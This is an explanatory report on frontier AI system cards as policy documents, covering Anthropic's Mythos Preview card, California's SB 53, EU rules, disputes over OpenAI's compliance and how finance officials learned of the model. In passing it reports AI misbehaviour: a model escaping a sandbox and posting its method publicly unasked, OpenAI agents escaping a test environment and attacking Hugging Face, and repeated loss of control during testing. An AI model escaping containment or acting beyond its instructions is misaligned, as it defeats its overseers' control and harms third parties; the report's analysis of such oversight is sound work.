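# How AI developers' system cards are used as policy documents, and what they do to regulators and financial institutions

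## What is a system card, and what does a long one contain?

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes about a new model. It describes what the model can do, how staff and outside testers looked for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, which safeguards apply to it, and what risks remain. Developers write these cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. System cards began as technical documentation for people who build software. By 2026 some cards ran to hundreds of pages, and central bankers and finance ministers were reacting to their contents.

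The card at the centre of that reaction is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published it on 7 April 2026, having decided not to offer the model to the general public. Officials also learned about the model from private briefings, a launch announcement and the press, so the card's own effect takes some work to isolate. Most of the card covers matters other than the one that worried officials.

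### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards online in late 2018 and presented them at a conference in January 2019. A model card was a short note for users, published with a machine-learning model, on what the model was for, how well it worked and where it worked badly.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the term "system card". Meta's researchers argued that risk arises where data, model and product interact, so a document about the model alone misses much of it. The paper compares a model to an engine, which needs a chassis and wheels to go anywhere. OpenAI used the term for the safety document it issued with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described, among other things, how outside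 experts had probed the model for dangerous uses before release.

Usage has been inconsistent ever since. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards for frontier models, while Meta had 22 system cards that explained to ordinary users how features of Facebook and Instagram work. Google kept the older name, model card, and Microsoft called its documents Transparency Notes. The Red Hat researchers complained that buyers cannot easily compare products without a common structure.

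The long cards have also moved away from Meta's original argument. In the alignment part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it mostly tested the underlying model in various set-ups and did not concentrate on the Claude products people use. Much of this system card is therefore about the model, as a model card would be.

### Who writes a card, when, and for whom

The developer writes the system card. The title page of the Mythos Preview card has a date and a web address but no authors' names. The research groups METR and Epoch AI, along with government bodies, tested the model before release, and Anthropic reports their results in the card. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces some posts about the drafting by Drake Thomas of Anthropic. Thomas recalls writing blunter early versions of a passage on how poorly current safety methods would work for superhuman AI,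 and would have pushed for changes to the published wording given more time. This is one employee's recollection, but it suggests that colleagues negotiate the wording and that the launch date limits the time they have to do so.

Anthropic's policy is to publish a system card with each major model release, and some laws now impose additional duties. The company published three in under seven weeks: a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

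A card can also change after publication. On 8 April, one day after release, Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card that had come from a different model, and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Anthropic made larger changes to the June card. On 10 June the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage about measures that limited the model's help with building rival AI systems. The next day Anthropic altered those measures and rewrote the passages that described them. On 25 June it corrected the executive summary, which for sixteen days had rated the risk of the model acting against its users' or developer's wishes as "low", while the full assessment rated it "very low". Anyone who cites a card in an official paper therefore needs to give the date of the copy.

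Sidhpurwala and colleagues had in mind readers at organisations that adopt AI and must judge how often it will fail, and they list financial services and banking among the industries that need this information. Parts of the Mythos Preview card suit those readers. For example, Anthropic urges organisations with access to the model not to use it where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. Other parts assume specialist knowledge, such as an orientation for people who already know the company's earlier cards. In April 2026, finance officials had a different reason to read the card. They worried that somebody might use such a model to attack a bank, including one that had never bought AI.

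### The documents around the card

The card has companions, and Anthropic put some of the most important material in them. Three came with Mythos Preview:

- a launch post for Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software;
- a technical blog post with the detailed findings on real software;
- an alignment risk update, which covers the danger from the model's own misbehaviour.

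Two further documents apply across Anthropic's models. The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, which sets out the catastrophic risks the company tests for and what it does about them. Periodic Risk Reports apply that policy to everything the company has built. Anthropic says a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from all its models, given the safeguards in place, while a card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. A finance ministry that wants to know the total danger therefore needs to read the Risk Report as well as the card.

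Launch announcements serve a different purpose from system cards. Anthropic's November announcement of its newest models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with gains in coding, reasoning and vision and soon gives the price. The June announcement gives the results of Anthropic's alignment tests in one paragraph and refers readers to the card for the rest.

### The Mythos Preview card by page count

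The numbered pages of the April card end at 245. Its contents list divides them as follows.

| Part of the card | Pages | Number of pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, changelog, abstract, contents | 1–9 | 9 | 4% |
| Introduction and release decision | 10–15 | 6 | 2% |
| Tests under the safety framework | 16–46 | 31 | 13% |
| Cyber abilities | 47–53 | 7 | 3% |
| Alignment assessment | 54–144 | 91 | 37% |
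| Model welfare | 145–183 | 39 | 16% |
| General capabilities | 184–198 | 15 | 6% |
| Impressions | 199–218 | 20 | 8% |
| Appendix | 219–245 | 27 | 11% |

The alignment assessment, by far the largest part, examines whether the model does what its developer and users want or instead deceives, oversteps and cuts corners. Anthropic begins it with incidents. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to break out of a sealed computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Most of the 91 pages are less dramatic, and 32 of them report on attempts to read the model's internal workings, for instance to detect whether it suspects it is being tested.

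In the model welfare section, the company examines whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. It says it is deeply uncertain about this. It interviewed the model about its circumstances, compared the answers with internal signals that the company associates with emotions, and commissioned assessments from a research organisation and a clinical psychiatrist. The "Impressions" section contains striking outputs that staff gathered. The framework tests mainly concern chemical and biological weapons and whether AI could take over AI research.

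That leaves seven pages, just under 3% of the document, for cybersecurity, the subject that alarmed finance officials. An appendix table summarising the model's answers to welfare questions is about as long. The card also discusses cybersecurity in the release decision, in the incident above and in a seven-page appendix on malicious use of AI agents, but counting that appendix would still bring the share to less than 6%. Much of the substance is in the technical blog post, to which Anthropic refers readers on the first page of the cyber section. Mowshowitz wrote that the section's test results "can be approximated with 'yes.'" He went through the rest of the card at great length but left this section out because he considered it the wrong place to find out what the model could do.

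He had a point about the tests. One of them, Cybench, consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and the model solved all 35 that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt. Anthropic itself considers the benchmark too easy to reveal much about current models. The seven pages therefore rely more on evidence closer to real attacks. Two terms from those pages recur in almost every official document on the subject.

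A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to do so. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, with little human steering, found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases wrote working code to take advantage of them, called exploits. An attacker with such an exploit has an advantage over defenders until someone writes a fix and everyone affected installs it.

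A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The designers plant weaknesses that real organisations often have, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and the attacker must chain several break-ins across different machines to reach a goal such as stealing particular data. Outside testers ran Mythos Preview on several ranges, and according to Anthropic it was the first model to finish one of these private ranges. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a range that imitates industrial control systems. The ranges lacked many of the defences that a real network might have, so success on one is far from proof that the model could steal from a bank.

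Central banks care about this because banks use much of the same software to keep records, settle trades and send payments. A flaw in a widely used operating system can expose many banks at once. When one bank cannot pay, others go without money they were relying on, and customers who cannot reach their accounts may start to doubt banks that are working normally. Central banks operate or oversee payment systems, lend to banks that run short of cash and, in many countries, supervise banks, so they would have to deal with a widespread software failure within hours.

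### The stated purpose, and the decision to withhold the model

In the abstract of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic writes that the findings will inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards. In the introduction, it adds that it thinks it is important to document and learn about the model while developing the next generation for general use. Neither statement of purpose mentions regulators or banks.

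The decision to withhold the model gets similarly brief treatment. Anthropic attributes it largely to the model's cyber abilities, which could help attackers find and exploit flaws as much as they help defenders find and repair them. The company therefore gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive work. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

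In a footnote on page 13, Anthropic states that its decision to keep its best model off the market "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The reason is on the next page, where the risks weighed under the policy include known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The company's overall conclusion there is that catastrophic risks remain low. An official who read only this formal risk assessment could have missed that Anthropic was withholding the model.

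Mowshowitz was alarmed that the framework had missed the one danger serious enough to stop a release, though he took some comfort from Anthropic's decision to hold back anyway. He also found it odd that the company left cyber out as a major category when, by his account, it already knew about the model. The dates give his account some support, since Anthropic adopted the third version of the policy in February 2026 and put an early Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February. The footnote weakens the case for treating these frameworks as a substitute for regulation. The restraint that impressed officials was a management decision, and nothing in the policy would have prevented a release.

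### How long the cards have become

By June, Anthropic was ready to offer a model of this class to everyone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as their *System Card* (2026) describes. These lengths come from the cards' page numbers and contents lists.

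| Models | Date of card | Total pages | Cyber | Alignment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 245 | 7 (3%) | 91 (37%) | 39 (16%) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 317 | 12 (4%) | 119 (38%) | 34 (11%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 212 | 14 (7%) | 49 (23%) | 27 (13%) |

The day after the June card's release, Willison reported its length as 319 pages; the copy that Anthropic revised on 25 June ends at page 317. Three cards from one company over five months are a small sample, and they do not show steady growth. September's card is the shortest of the three, and a shorter alignment assessment accounts for two thirds of the drop from June. Length also depends on what a developer includes in the card. The alignment risk update was a separate document in April and became a five-page section of the card in June, so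 a longer card does not always mean that the company has disclosed more.

The order of topics has become stable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a guide to the card for the November models, follows the same sequence as the June and September cards, from the safety framework through cyber and safeguards to alignment. The cyber section doubled in length between April and September, although the whole document shrank. Much of the extra space went to safeguards, which had needed little coverage when only selected partners could use the model. About half of the September section's fourteen pages cover what the public version's safeguards block and how hard testers found it to get around them.

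## What legal force does a system card have?

Developers published system cards for nearly three years before California gave them a legal function. Until then, a card was a company's public statement about its own product, limited mainly by consumer law, which forbids companies from misleading their customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "transparency report", and a system card can serve as one.

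### California's SB 53

The legislature opens the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), by noting that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

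The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest training runs. When such a developer releases a new model, or before, it must publish some basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as a "large frontier developer" and must add summaries of:

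- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The four summaries would probably fit in a few pages. The next clause of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) lets a developer publish them inside a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded that developers who already gave this information in their cards would comply. That is convenient for the companies, but it works against the legislature's finding that reporting should be "standardized". The act sets no format, so the summaries can be anywhere in a 300-page card.

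A system card matters legally because of its link to the safety framework that a large developer must write, publish and comply with. The act lists ten topics that the framework must address, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but it sets no minimum level of safety and no standard for the tests. If a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention those developers.

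SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. As worded, the exemption protects only statements, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework could still owe a penalty for not following it.

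Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what worried finance officials in April. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A gang that closely directs a model's attack on a bank does not obviously fit any of these categories,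 and a fall in the bank's share price does not count as property damage. Anthropic's cyber findings in the Mythos Preview card therefore went well beyond what the law clearly required.

The act probably required some public report on Mythos Preview, assuming that its training passed the computing threshold. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The Glasswing partners used the model for defensive work, which was arguably neither development nor evaluation. A developer that keeps a model entirely in-house does not have to publish a report on it. It must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

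### What Europe keeps confidential

The EU AI Act is binding law. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm from AI, not specifically to the financial system.

A signatory sends two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Its Safety and Security Framework sets out how it manages risk in general, and a Model Report applies that framework to a particular model. In the Model Report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and document the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the corresponding internal step, in which OpenAI records why it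 finds a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

The public is entitled only to summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of a fuller document. A system card can serve as the public summary of a Model Report, but it does not replace the report. Under the code, signatories send the full report to the AI Office, not to central banks or finance ministries, so a European bank supervisor may know only what the developer chose to put in its card.

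The European rules also restrict releases more directly. Under the code, a signatory may put a model on the EU market only if it has judged the systemic risk acceptable, as the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. SB 53 has no such rule. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. CMS called California's penalty of $1 million per violation "hardly a major disincentive".

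It was unclear whether any of this applied to Mythos Preview in April. The AI Act covers models on the EU market and AI systems whose output people use in the EU. CMS was unsure whether the Act would cover a model that Europeans could not access but that somebody used to hack European systems. It thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before market release. The limited release may therefore have triggered a public reporting duty in California but not in Europe.

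### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that the law would create an office to oversee AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers.

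| Law | Who | What | By when | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Basic facts about the model | At or before release | Public | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | At or before release | Public | $1 million per violation |
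| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
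| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Framework to the public; incidents to the state | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Full framework and Model Report | Before the model goes on the EU market | AI Office, in confidence | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the Act |
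| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Summaries of both documents | No fixed date; where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Public | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the Act |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted at the time that this was the first such requirement in any state.

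### The card as evidence against its author

Critics were using cards this way before SB 53. In March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4, an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The group asked the commission to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. It used the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI had described risks such as bias and disinformation, to argue that the company knew about these risks when it released the product. Newspapers reported in July 2023 that the commission was investigating OpenAI over data security and false statements about people, a narrower set of concerns than the group had taken from the card.

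SB 53 allowed critics to make more specific allegations. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework at the time, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards once a model reached "High" capability in cybersecurity. These were meant to guard against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had classed the model as High and apparently released it without them.

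Much of the case against OpenAI is in its own *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where OpenAI calls the model its first launch with High cyber capability. OpenAI says it monitors the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. It also says it has no robust way to measure "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. In a note, OpenAI writes that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers could take it to require the safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, but OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

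OpenAI relied on that note in its defence. It told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests or in the judgement of internal experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that the framework did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

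OpenAI's weakest point is that its card handles uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had High cyber capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also lacked a reliable test for autonomy, yet there it proceeded as though the model fell short of High. Mowshowitz made this objection in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and it holds even if one accepts OpenAI's reading of the framework. A court would have to decide whether the inconsistency amounts to a violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

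In September the Midas Project made a further allegation, about what OpenAI had left out of its system cards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI adopted in May covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three risk tiers, though those for manipulation are still undeveloped. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that did not mention the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

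That reply has some merit on cyber risk. The new framework's description of tier 2 closely matches the definition of High capability in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card, so a reader can translate one scale into the other. Readers can't do this for loss of control because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI's promise to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" also gives it some leeway, but SB 53 itself requires it to publish results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its new framework, the public report should have included a summary. If it did not do the assessment, it has to explain how it followed the framework. The missing section therefore looks harder to defend than the disputed wording in February. Neither allegation has so far led to a publicly announced penalty.

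California has meanwhile sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is partly because the act counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and its other definitions are also narrow. In August, OpenAI proposed that California expand its requirements, though Fortune (2026) quoted an AI executive who warned that smaller competitors might struggle with the cost.

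California's Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in mid-November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not identify a system card as the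 source of the assurances, but the suit shows that a state can challenge a developer's safety claims under general law, whether or not a transparency statute applies. Securities law, which protects investors from misleading statements, is another possible route.

### What the duties do to the text

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the law made it possible to hold OpenAI to its framework, but Mowshowitz thought it also punished the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. The Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for a complaint against a rival with a vaguer framework and a less candid card.

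Many frameworks are already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because a young field was being held to the standards of established industries. But the study also found many commitments missing or under-specified, and a developer cannot easily violate an imprecise commitment.

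OpenAI's separation of its two frameworks may be an early example of the pressure to promise less. The company names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework for SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that it says "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI may have separated them only for clarity, because California and the EU define risks and covered models in their own ways. Even so, it can now argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework does not violate the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. It would still have to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

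The law has also pushed developers to be more open. The four risk categories in OpenAI's new framework are the ones the EU code requires signatories to consider, and they include loss of control, which the older framework lacks. Regulation thus got OpenAI to officially list a serious danger, and the Midas Project could then ask why the cards did not cover it. The false-statement rule gives developers another reason to be open, because leaving out a known weakness can make an otherwise accurate passage misleading. OpenAI may have written the note about its ambiguous wording partly to avoid that problem.

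Companies seem to have more reason to commit to less than to commit to more. A precise promise creates a legal risk with every model release, while SB 53 merely "encourages" disclosure beyond the minimum. The fines are too small to determine how much companies promise. Mowshowitz doubted that a few million dollars would be worth delaying a release by even a day, and thought the law's main benefit was that critics could now make the simple claim that OpenAI appeared to have broken it.

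These laws also don't explain why some cards are so long. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February, when SB 53 applied to both companies. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic's card had 212 pages and OpenAI's had 33. OpenAI's model was specialised for programmers, which accounts for some of the difference, but Anthropic published most of its card's contents voluntarily.

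Independent audits could make it harder for developers to report vaguely or selectively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened its bad results. It calls for auditors to check developers' claims against confidential records, staff interviews and the models themselves. How much Illinois gains from its audits will depend on that access. The paper describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still rely heavily on information from the company they are auditing.

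## How did finance officials learn what the Mythos Preview card reports?

Senior officials in Washington knew about Mythos Preview at least nine days before Anthropic published its system card, and some heard about it from the company. The press had also written about the model, because Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft of its launch material. Officials in other countries seem to have learned about it later and in less detail, often from news reports about what the Americans were doing.

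### The leak and the private warnings

On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable online data store. One was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft warned that a wave of such models would outpace defenders, so the company planned to give defenders early access. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the data store and confirmed that it was testing the model. The central warning and the plan for a limited release were public twelve days before the card, but Nolan's account of the draft includes no specific software flaws or test scores to support the warning.

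Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". If Axios paraphrased the warning correctly, Anthropic went further in private than in the card's cyber section, where it describes what the model did in tests and makes no forecast for the year.

The Treasury was involved by about the end of March. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a phone call with technology executives one week before the launch. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call, as did the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and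 two security companies. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* dates the call to April without giving the day, and says a White House briefing on Mythos had increased Vance's concern. Bessent had probably heard something about the model's abilities by then, though neither report says what.

In Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an Anthropic official says the company briefed senior people across the US government before any external release. They included people at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical systems such as power plants and banks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Anthropic gave a similar account in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* and said it had offered to help the government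 evaluate the model. It was unclear whether the government had accepted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later confirmed the briefings in public, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic briefed "key industry stakeholders" as well as officials before the release, according to a source in Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says many partners had already used the model for several weeks. JPMorgan may therefore have been testing Mythos Preview before most bank supervisors had heard of it.

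Most of the public information about the briefings' content comes from Anthropic, which has given little more than a list of topics. The company says it discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". It is unclear from these accounts which officials attended or whether they received any documents, and neither of the two agencies Anthropic named is the Treasury or the Federal Reserve. Some governments may also have had their own evidence, because the outside testers mentioned in the card included government organisations, which Anthropic does not name.

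### The meeting on 7 April

On Tuesday 7 April, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators consider all of these banks important to the stability of the financial system. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people who said the two officials wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

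Powell's presence meant that the Fed was involved, which some of Bloomberg's sources took as a sign that the concern was systemic risk. The Fed supervises banks and sets interest rates independently of the White House. A warning about Anthropic from the Treasury alone might have looked like part of the Trump administration's quarrel with the company. The two were then in court because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on military use.

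The published card cannot have prompted the meeting. Both have the same date, so Bessent or Powell would have had to find the seven pages on cyber abilities in a 245-page document, conclude that banks were in danger and assemble five chief executives, all on the day the card appeared. Bessent had also been questioning Amodei and other executives a week earlier.

Officials called the meeting at short notice. One of Reuters' sources says the invitations went out when most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* quotes a person saying it "was added to their calendars at the last minute". Officials may have picked the day because they knew the launch was coming, though White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett's explanation was that the bankers were in town.

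Given the date, officials could not have read the published card, but they could have known its findings. Anthropic had been using the model internally since February, so it could have briefed officials on the same test results or shown them a draft of the card, though none of the reports on the briefings mentions a draft. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions" between Anthropic and the government. This is the most likely explanation, but the firm gives little evidence for it beyond the timing. For its facts about the model, the firm cites the launch announcement and the technical blog post, not the card.

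Later accounts can make the launch look like the cause of the meeting with the banks. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a study for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, correctly reports that Bessent and Powell convened the banks "within 24 hours" of the announcement, but it omits the call with Amodei and the earlier private warnings.

Reports also disagree about where the meeting took place and whether Anthropic attended. American Banker says the meeting was at the White House and that Anthropic executives were there. Bloomberg and Reuters, like Hassett, place it at the Treasury, and neither outlet lists Anthropic among those present. The Treasury is the better-supported location. Anthropic's attendance is harder to settle, but it matters because it determines whether the bank chiefs heard the company's findings from the company itself or heard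 a version that officials had chosen.

### How the news reached other countries

Bloomberg revealed the meeting on Thursday 9 April, and a Treasury spokesperson confirmed it the next day, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Warn Major Banks of Anthropic Mythos Cyber Threat*. The same day, Canada's finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives met to discuss cybersecurity, including Anthropic's model. They may have arranged the Canadian meeting before Bloomberg published its story.

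Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said he found out on the same Friday. In Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), he tells an audience at Columbia University on 14 April that the war in the Gulf had seemed the latest challenge until, "I think it was last Friday", he woke to learn that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". That was three days after Anthropic published the card and one day after the Bloomberg report, so the press coverage of the American meeting probably alerted him. But this was a passing remark in a speech, and his staff may have known sooner.

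The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, had tested Mythos itself. City AM's *Bank of England* reports that, a few days before Bailey spoke, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan had called Mythos the most capable model the institute had ever tested. Within days the Bank of England had put Mythos on the agenda of two groups through which it discusses disruption and AI with the industry. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) says the British Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre would join these meetings.

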